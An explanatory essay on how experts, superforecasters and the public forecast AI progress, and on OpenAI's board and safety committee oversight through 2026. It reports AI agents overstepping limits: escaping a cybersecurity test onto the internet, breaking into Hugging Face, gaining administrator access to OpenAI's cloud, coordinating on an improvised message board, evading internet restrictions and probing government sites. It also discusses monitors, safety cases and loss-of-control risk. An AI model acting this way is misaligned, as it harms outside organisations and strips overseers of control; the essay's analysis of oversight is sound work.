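A director who defers to an AI expert adopts the expert's mistakes as well as their knowledge. AI experts are much more hopeful about the technology than the public, but until recently both groups expected it to improve more slowly than it did. So did superforecasters, people who have made accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Overseers who felt some urgency about AI's capabilities were therefore closer to the truth than those who felt none. But so far, the accuracy of people's predictions about capabilities has not indicated who is right about the chance of a catastrophe.

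### Hopeful experts and a worried public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions about AI. The results appear in McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
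| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | about 60% |

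The two groups disagree about whether AI will turn out well, but they largely agree about regulation and several specific problems. Most experts don't want to be left unregulated, though an overseer who hears that they are optimistic might assume they do.

Pew drew its public sample at random from US home addresses. It found experts by listing authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, then asking them to confirm that their work concerned AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so not all of these experts build AI systems. There is no reliable census of AI experts, so Pew could not adjust the experts' answers to match the whole profession, and the answers represent only the experts who replied.

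Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A board that takes all its technical advice from industry will probably hear the more trusting view.

Superforecasters are hopeful about AI, even though most of them lack the stake in it that people with AI careers have. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over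 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. LEAP's members of the public are much more hopeful than Pew's, perhaps because people who agree to keep forecasting AI are unusually interested in it.

### Is public worry a mistake about probability?

Public worry about AI resembles a pattern that the psychologist Paul Slovic described in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*. He and his colleagues had asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, both ranked nuclear power first. Fifteen specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first.

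The specialists' rankings closely followed how many people each hazard killed in a year. Laypeople could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgments of risk depended more on other things, which Slovic grouped into two main factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when people feel they have no control over a hazard, when it could kill many at once, or when some people bear the danger while others get the benefits. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

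Frontier AI probably scores high on both factors. It is new, even its developers can't fully explain how it works, and most people have no say in whether a company builds the next model.

Slovic thought laypeople were sometimes misinformed but had a richer idea of risk than the specialists. A count of deaths leaves out whether people agreed to a danger, whether it threatens future generations, and what an accident reveals about a technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagreed in *The Laws of Fear*, his 2002 review of Slovic's work. He argued that many lay judgments are simply errors, because people overrate dangers that come easily to mind and pay too little attention to how unlikely they are. A government that follows public fear may then spend heavily on small dangers and neglect larger ones.

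In May and June 2026, LEAP asked people how likely it was that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The public was the least hopeful about AI but thought this kind of disaster least likely. Overestimating the probability of disasters this large therefore can't explain why the public is gloomier. Its other worries are a more likely reason. In Pew's survey, 57% of the public but 37% of experts were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people, and the public was more than twice as likely as experts to be highly concerned about job losses.

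The public could still be wrong about those things, and knowing how AI works would help someone predict its effect on employment. But expertise in machine learning doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much human connection is worth, or whether a company may expose people to a danger they haven't accepted. A director who dismisses public concern as ignorance would be mistaking a disagreement about values for a factual error.

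### What Americans want done

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of US adults from late September 2026. In the poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When given four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

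Support for a pause is about twice as high in polls that ask only about a pause. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology was safe. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% favored pausing both AI development and data center construction.

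Most of this difference probably comes from the answer options the polls offered. Someone content with a slowdown may agree to a pause if the pollster offers nothing milder. The *Journal* question, as Austin describes it, also combined two issues, one of them data centers, which many people oppose for reasons unrelated to safety, such as electricity prices. A legislator could therefore reasonably say that most Americans want companies to slow down, but not that most want them to stop.

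Quinnipiac also found that 69% thought it was important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that the poll doesn't show how people rank this against safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives some indication. It reports another poll from the same week, in which about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important goal for the government, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Competitive urgency evidently has some public support, but less than caution does.

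The second poll, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), surveyed 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

Both polls followed a summer of AI security incidents, which may have raised the numbers. But the Future of Life Institute's result dates from the year before, and the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do them more harm than good had barely changed since March.

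None of these polls measures calibration. In Quinnipiac's survey, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but a person could reasonably be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Unlike attitudes, forecasts can be scored for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers.

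According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Both groups did badly on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four results that later occurred.

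| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

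A single surprise would prove little, but if the four results had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities correct, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 3 in 100,000. The same calculation with the experts' probabilities gives 1 in 500.

The four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models produced them all. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The superforecasters in particular were much too sure that AI would not improve so quickly. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, their four probabilities would get a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' would get 0.58, where lower is better and always saying 50% would get 0.25.

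Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines actually removed. On each of these questions the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. The AI experts' better record may therefore come partly from optimism about their own field as well as from insight.

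Educated members of the public did much worse than either group. Their average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Overseers with no training in AI or forecasting may perform more like this group than like the experts, though nobody has tested them.

Individual forecasters were also less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The questions suited these rules, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But the median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A safety committee would probably learn more from the median of several advisers' estimates than from its most impressive adviser's estimate, and it could also extrapolate the current trend.

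### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

LEAP began in 2025, when AI's rapid improvement was already obvious, but its experts still underestimated progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts.

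The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the set contained only 15 hard problems, and that other models had collectively solved three of them already. GPT-5.2 solved five. Still, a forecast meant for 2030 was out of date within a few months.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long the software tasks that AI models can complete would be by the end of the year. The forecasts used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a score of 3 hours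 and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, that score was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two.

The superforecasters seem to have learned from their mistakes. The panel rated how much AI would matter by 2040 in two surveys nine months apart, using a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public.

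Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for an AI that can do eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation. Superforecasters and experts both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. It is too early to check these dates, but the small change in the public's ratings suggests that people who don't follow AI closely are slow to revise their expectations. An overseer who formed her view of AI two years ago may be relying on forecasts that have already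 proved wrong.

Superforecasters expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts or the public did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates for AI beating the superforecasters' score on a forecasting test: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test. That result leaves the forecast open, because the panel was predicting when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the test compares the latest models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment has a reason to object because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the old baseline is a real weakness.

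### Forecasters who got closer

A survey of 421 people who follow AI closely produced better forecasts of how AI would perform in 2025. They had joined mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research, but they overestimated progress on a software engineering test, predicting 88% when the best model scored 80.9%.

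Their least accurate forecast on these tests was in cybersecurity, the field in which OpenAI later judged Astra to be Critical. They expected AI to solve 62% of a set of professional hacking problems, but it solved 82%. Some had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

The same people also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Together, the forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, although three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. Epoch AI thinks the last forecast was too low mainly because forecasters underestimated how much a model could help a non-expert with biology.

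Most of these people were already alarmed about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters thought this had more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their accuracy is evidence against the idea that people who worry about AI must be exaggerating what it can do. But those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't show that the most alarmed people make the best forecasts.

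Some forecasters did expect faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI research becoming automated and producing superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on its numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. An overseer who had relied on *AI 2027* would have overestimated the speed of progress, but would have been closer to the truth than one who had relied on the 2022 superforecasters.

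### Which groups missed by most

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed many of these forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

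Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 was more optimistic than most, but it was also too low. He puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2.

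The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

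AI revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated the growth, projecting $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low scores as slow progress. A score that doubles every six months will go from 4% to 32% in 18 months, but someone who sees only that it rose from 2% to 4% may conclude that AI has barely improved. An overseer without a technical background could easily make this mistake when reading test results. The staff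 who prepare the results could help by showing several past scores and the trend alongside the latest score.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than his main conclusion. He didn't give them all the same questions, and executives' public statements are often too vague to score. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating industry hype, so he has a reason to emphasize forecasts that proved too low. But the 2022 tournament and LEAP show the same pattern, and both recorded their forecasts in advance.

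Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Companies may change their plans in response to superhuman scores on a mathematics test long before there is any effect on a country's economy.

### How much urgency was warranted

These errors justify preparing urgently for more capable models. A committee that expects to need a safeguard in three years should plan for possibly needing it in one. Legislators should do the same, because their laws may take a year or two to come into force. If they start drafting only after a capability appears, the law will probably come too late.

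These forecasts are a much weaker reason to release a model quickly. Competitive urgency depends on how far behind the second-best company is, which a forecast of the best score in the world doesn't show. Fast progress means a rival can catch up sooner, but also that the next model may have dangerous abilities its developer hasn't tested for. In LEAP's survey on risk, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress makes AI more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

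Overseers could also overcorrect. The climate forecasts and *AI 2027* show that people can expect too much of a technology, and three years of surprises in one direction don't guarantee a fourth. The superforecasters' worst error was to give the mathematics gold medal a 2.3% chance. If they had said 20%, they would still have thought it unlikely but been much less wrong. Friedman advised the national security officials to make their answers less certain, and that advice would have helped the superforecasters more than a general rule that AI always moves faster than expected.

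### Forecasts of catastrophe

In its survey on risk, LEAP also asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
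|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 2022 tournament gives directors little reason to trust these risk estimates just because AI experts predicted capabilities better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of humanity's long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't support either side of the argument about catastrophe. The test was limited to 38 questions, and the next large set won't have answers until 2030.

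Scoring the catastrophe forecasts directly would hardly help. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, someone who gave it a 1% chance will add 0.0001 to her Brier score, and someone who said 0.08% will add practically nothing, even though the estimates differ by a factor of more than twelve, which could matter enormously to a decision about releasing a model. Brier scores of past forecasts can show that an expert understands how fast AI is improving, but not whether she is right that the chance of disaster is 1% rather than 0.1%.

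Knowing how capable AI will become also isn't enough to predict its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. People also disagreed more within groups than between them.

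Two experts could also make the same accurate forecast of Astra's hacking skills but disagree about the risk of catastrophe, because they differ on whether attackers would get hold of the model, how well defenders would respond and whether the damage would spread. Experts in LEAP's survey disagreed partly because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An overseer who wants to know why an adviser puts the risk at 1% or 10% should therefore ask about these factors as well as the model.

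Smaller events will provide better tests of these forecasts. If a major AI harm event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters think there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. Combined with the median expert's 62% chance of such an event by 2050, this implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and a 31% chance by 2035.

The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

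## OpenAI's board and its safety committee, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within four days. The board's Safety and Security Committee has since gained an explicit right to halt a release. In 2026 people at OpenAI missed several warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face, and the company twice paused some of its most advanced work. Nearly all the published evidence about these events concerns executives and staff, so it is much easier to show that OpenAI made mistakes than to show whether its overseers were overconfident.

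Overconfidence is only one reason why oversight fails. Directors may never receive the information that would have changed their minds, or they may lack the power or independence to act on it. Each of these problems would leave a different record. We would expect overconfident directors to dismiss warnings they received, uninformed directors to have received none, and directors without power to try to act and fail, or to decide that trying is pointless.

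### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors put heavy pressure on the company. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that people still dispute exactly what happened. But an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the decision.

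The dismissal is therefore poor evidence of how well directors judge AI models, but better evidence of how much power they have. The board had the legal right to remove Altman but could not sustain the decision when staff and investors opposed it. A committee that halted a profitable release might meet the same opposition, and its members know that most of the directors who removed him in 2023 lost their seats.

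The other two explanations may also apply. The directors complained about the chief executive's candor, so they evidently thought they were missing information. They may have been too sure that the dismissal would stand, but nobody can check this because no director appears to have published a forecast made beforehand.

### Who can stop a release

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns 26% of it. According to Stokel-Walker, a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general established that the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. It also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee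 can halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, so it could stop a model because its members thought the rules were too lax.

By default, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates hears from the Safety Advisory Group and then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The board's safety committee can intervene. This procedure comes from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

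A Chinese news report, CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), describes the committee as having the final say over releases, including Astra's. That is true in the sense that the committee can overrule Altman, the chief executive, but a release goes ahead unless the committee objects. Members therefore have to notice a problem in time and be confident enough to overrule him. If every release needed their approval, members who felt unsure could simply withhold it. Under the current rule, a well-calibrated member who saw a 20% chance of serious failure might find it harder to object than a member who was wrongly certain of disaster.

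Much less is known about what the committee sees. OpenAI has not made clear which test results and incident reports reached the committee in 2026, or when. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public". Members who rely on the Safety Advisory Group and the executives get their evidence from people with an interest in the outcome.

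Aprill thinks the agreement with California protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out charitable grants. She worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by keeping the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. But the foundation owns 26% of the company, so it could also lose money from a long delay.

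### How twelve developers compare

Most frontier AI developers have committed in writing to very little independent oversight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic). The last column of the table shows the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

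| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap between ordinary and best practice is by far the largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may still have to invent ways to analyze the risks of frontier AI. But if companies can copy good governance from other industries, as the researchers also suggest, weak oversight is partly a choice.

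Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive dedicated to managing risk, for which it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role and scored 25% each, while the other eight companies, including OpenAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, so most of these boards have no promise of an auditor who can bring them bad news that executives would rather not pass on.

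The frameworks also give companies wide discretion. Many use phrases like "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several companies measure their models' risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, because each company could relax its standards when the others did.

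These scores measure written promises, and a company may behave better or worse than it promised. The comparison may also underrate OpenAI, since the committee's explicit right to halt a release comes from the agreement with California.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarizes the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes even earlier warnings, based partly on emails its reporters saw. The July date comes from a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

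| When | What people at OpenAI knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees told top executives that the newest models were not being properly monitored during tests | Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online when they weren't allowed to | The evaluation continued |
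| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 4 and 5 | A software service that the agents had misused became unstable and stopped working | OpenAI began responding to a security incident |

The executives knew about the monitoring because the two employees had told them. Their reported answer is some of the most direct evidence available that a deadline affected a safety decision at a frontier developer, but it doesn't prove that they were overconfident. An executive who misjudged the chance of an escape as 1% could have sent that reply, but so could one who put it at 20% and cared more about the release date, accepting a risk that fell largely on outsiders.

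Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, calls the company greedy and argues that its board should be liable if it takes no action against management. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, gives more detail on the employees' account. The two employees said that the company added no security procedures after their warning. Independent researchers also said that OpenAI at first paid little attention to flaws they reported, some of which exposed employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations.

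OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company is committed to safety and takes every report and concern seriously. He said it has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report a flaw. But he also said OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and that it had slowed some development.

The June decision looks more like misplaced confidence, since the on-call staff had seen an alert and judged it safe to carry on. But they may not have known what the internal team had seen a month earlier, in which case the failure was in communication between the two groups. It would also help to know how many false alarms the staff were used to, because a company that stopped every test after every alert could do little testing. OpenAI admits only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

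The published investigations don't settle this. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, but Jackson and Ford (2026) call its limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. More may come out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

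Testing was still under way two weeks after OpenAI began its response in July. According to Sabin, agents found a new way into the company's own systems on July 19 and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud. Either the responders were too sure they had the problem under control or they hadn't yet understood what had caused it.

We don't know whether any of these warnings reached the Safety and Security Committee before the attack. Employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. A warning might therefore have had to pass through several people before it reached a director. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic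 risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Even a well-informed committee could not have used its best-known power, halting a release, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The committee could have required better safety procedures for testing, but only if its members had taken an interest in a model that the public was never going to use.

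OpenAI's governance cannot fully explain the incidents either. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also broke out of tests and attacked other organizations' systems, although their boards work quite differently. OpenAI has had more such incidents than the others, according to the *Times*. That could reflect worse decisions. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of Abundant Security, blamed OpenAI's rapid growth and a greater interest in beating competitors than in securing its own systems.

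### Two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as the reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved resources to safety.

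In September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. On September 20, another model in training got around the company's internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

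The wider pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI says it lasted from September 20 to October 1, but the company seems to have stopped only the affected run at first. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on September 25 about agents' unexpected behavior on government websites. If so, most of the work continued for five days after the escape.

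Before this escape, OpenAI had written a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case was based on the assumptions that the restrictions would keep the model offline and that the monitors would notice if it got past them. The monitors did notice the escape, but the restrictions failed to keep the model offline, only two months after the Hugging Face attack had shown that OpenAI's models could break out of a closed environment.

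This is better evidence of misplaced confidence than anything published about June, because the safety case put a judgment on record in advance. But it gave no probability. Someone who thought the internet restrictions had an 80% chance of holding might still have approved the run, trusting the monitors to catch a failure. Missing information also played a part, since OpenAI apparently didn't know about the gap in its restrictions until the model found it.

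Condon quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Under that standard, overconfident leaders could restart sooner. Naming the tests that the new safeguards had to pass would have set a stricter standard. OpenAI did promise to verify that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again.

The announcements present both pauses as the company's decisions and don't credit the committee. The committee may have demanded them in private, or had nothing to do with them. Its power to halt a release could also have made executives more careful without its members acting, so the lack of a public intervention doesn't prove the committee was weak. CNMO科技 noted on September 10 that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered journalists' questions about his views.

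### Paul Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, another member of the committee, has been unusually open about his views. He helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 to found a research center on keeping AI under human control. He joined the foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026, and also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

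In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that rapidly improving AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behavior and results they can verify.

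Part of his reasoning was that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each generation of systems would then help build a better one, and progress might become extremely fast. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power or hide what they are doing. He thought the recent incidents showed that this danger was more than theoretical.

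The two estimates imply that the risk will grow. If it stayed at 4% a year, the risk over three years would be

1 − 0.96³ ≈ 11.5%

To reach 15%, it would have to average about 5.9% in each of the second and third years. That fits Christiano's argument about automated research, though he is very unsure when such automation will arrive. OpenAI has predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could easily take from several months to several years.

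He gave the figures in a footnote and warned against reading too much into them. They are his subjective beliefs about roughly how big the problem is, and he did not claim to have a model that could produce "precise or stable estimates". So it would be a mistake to treat 4% as clearly different from 3%, or to accuse him of changing his mind if he said 6% a year later.

Christiano's caution suggests that he isn't claiming more precision than he has, but it doesn't show that he is well calibrated. A year without a catastrophe would barely change his Brier score. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were much less worried, and their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1% even if progress was rapid. Christiano was estimating a different event, loss of control, although he thinks most people could die if it happened.

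Christiano's appointment gives the committee more expertise and a member who is clearly willing to express alarm. But he is one of several members. He was encouraged that the others, and OpenAI's leaders, were taking these issues seriously, though someone who put the risk at 0.1% could also take it seriously. Without their estimates, we can't tell whether they agree with him about the size of the risk.

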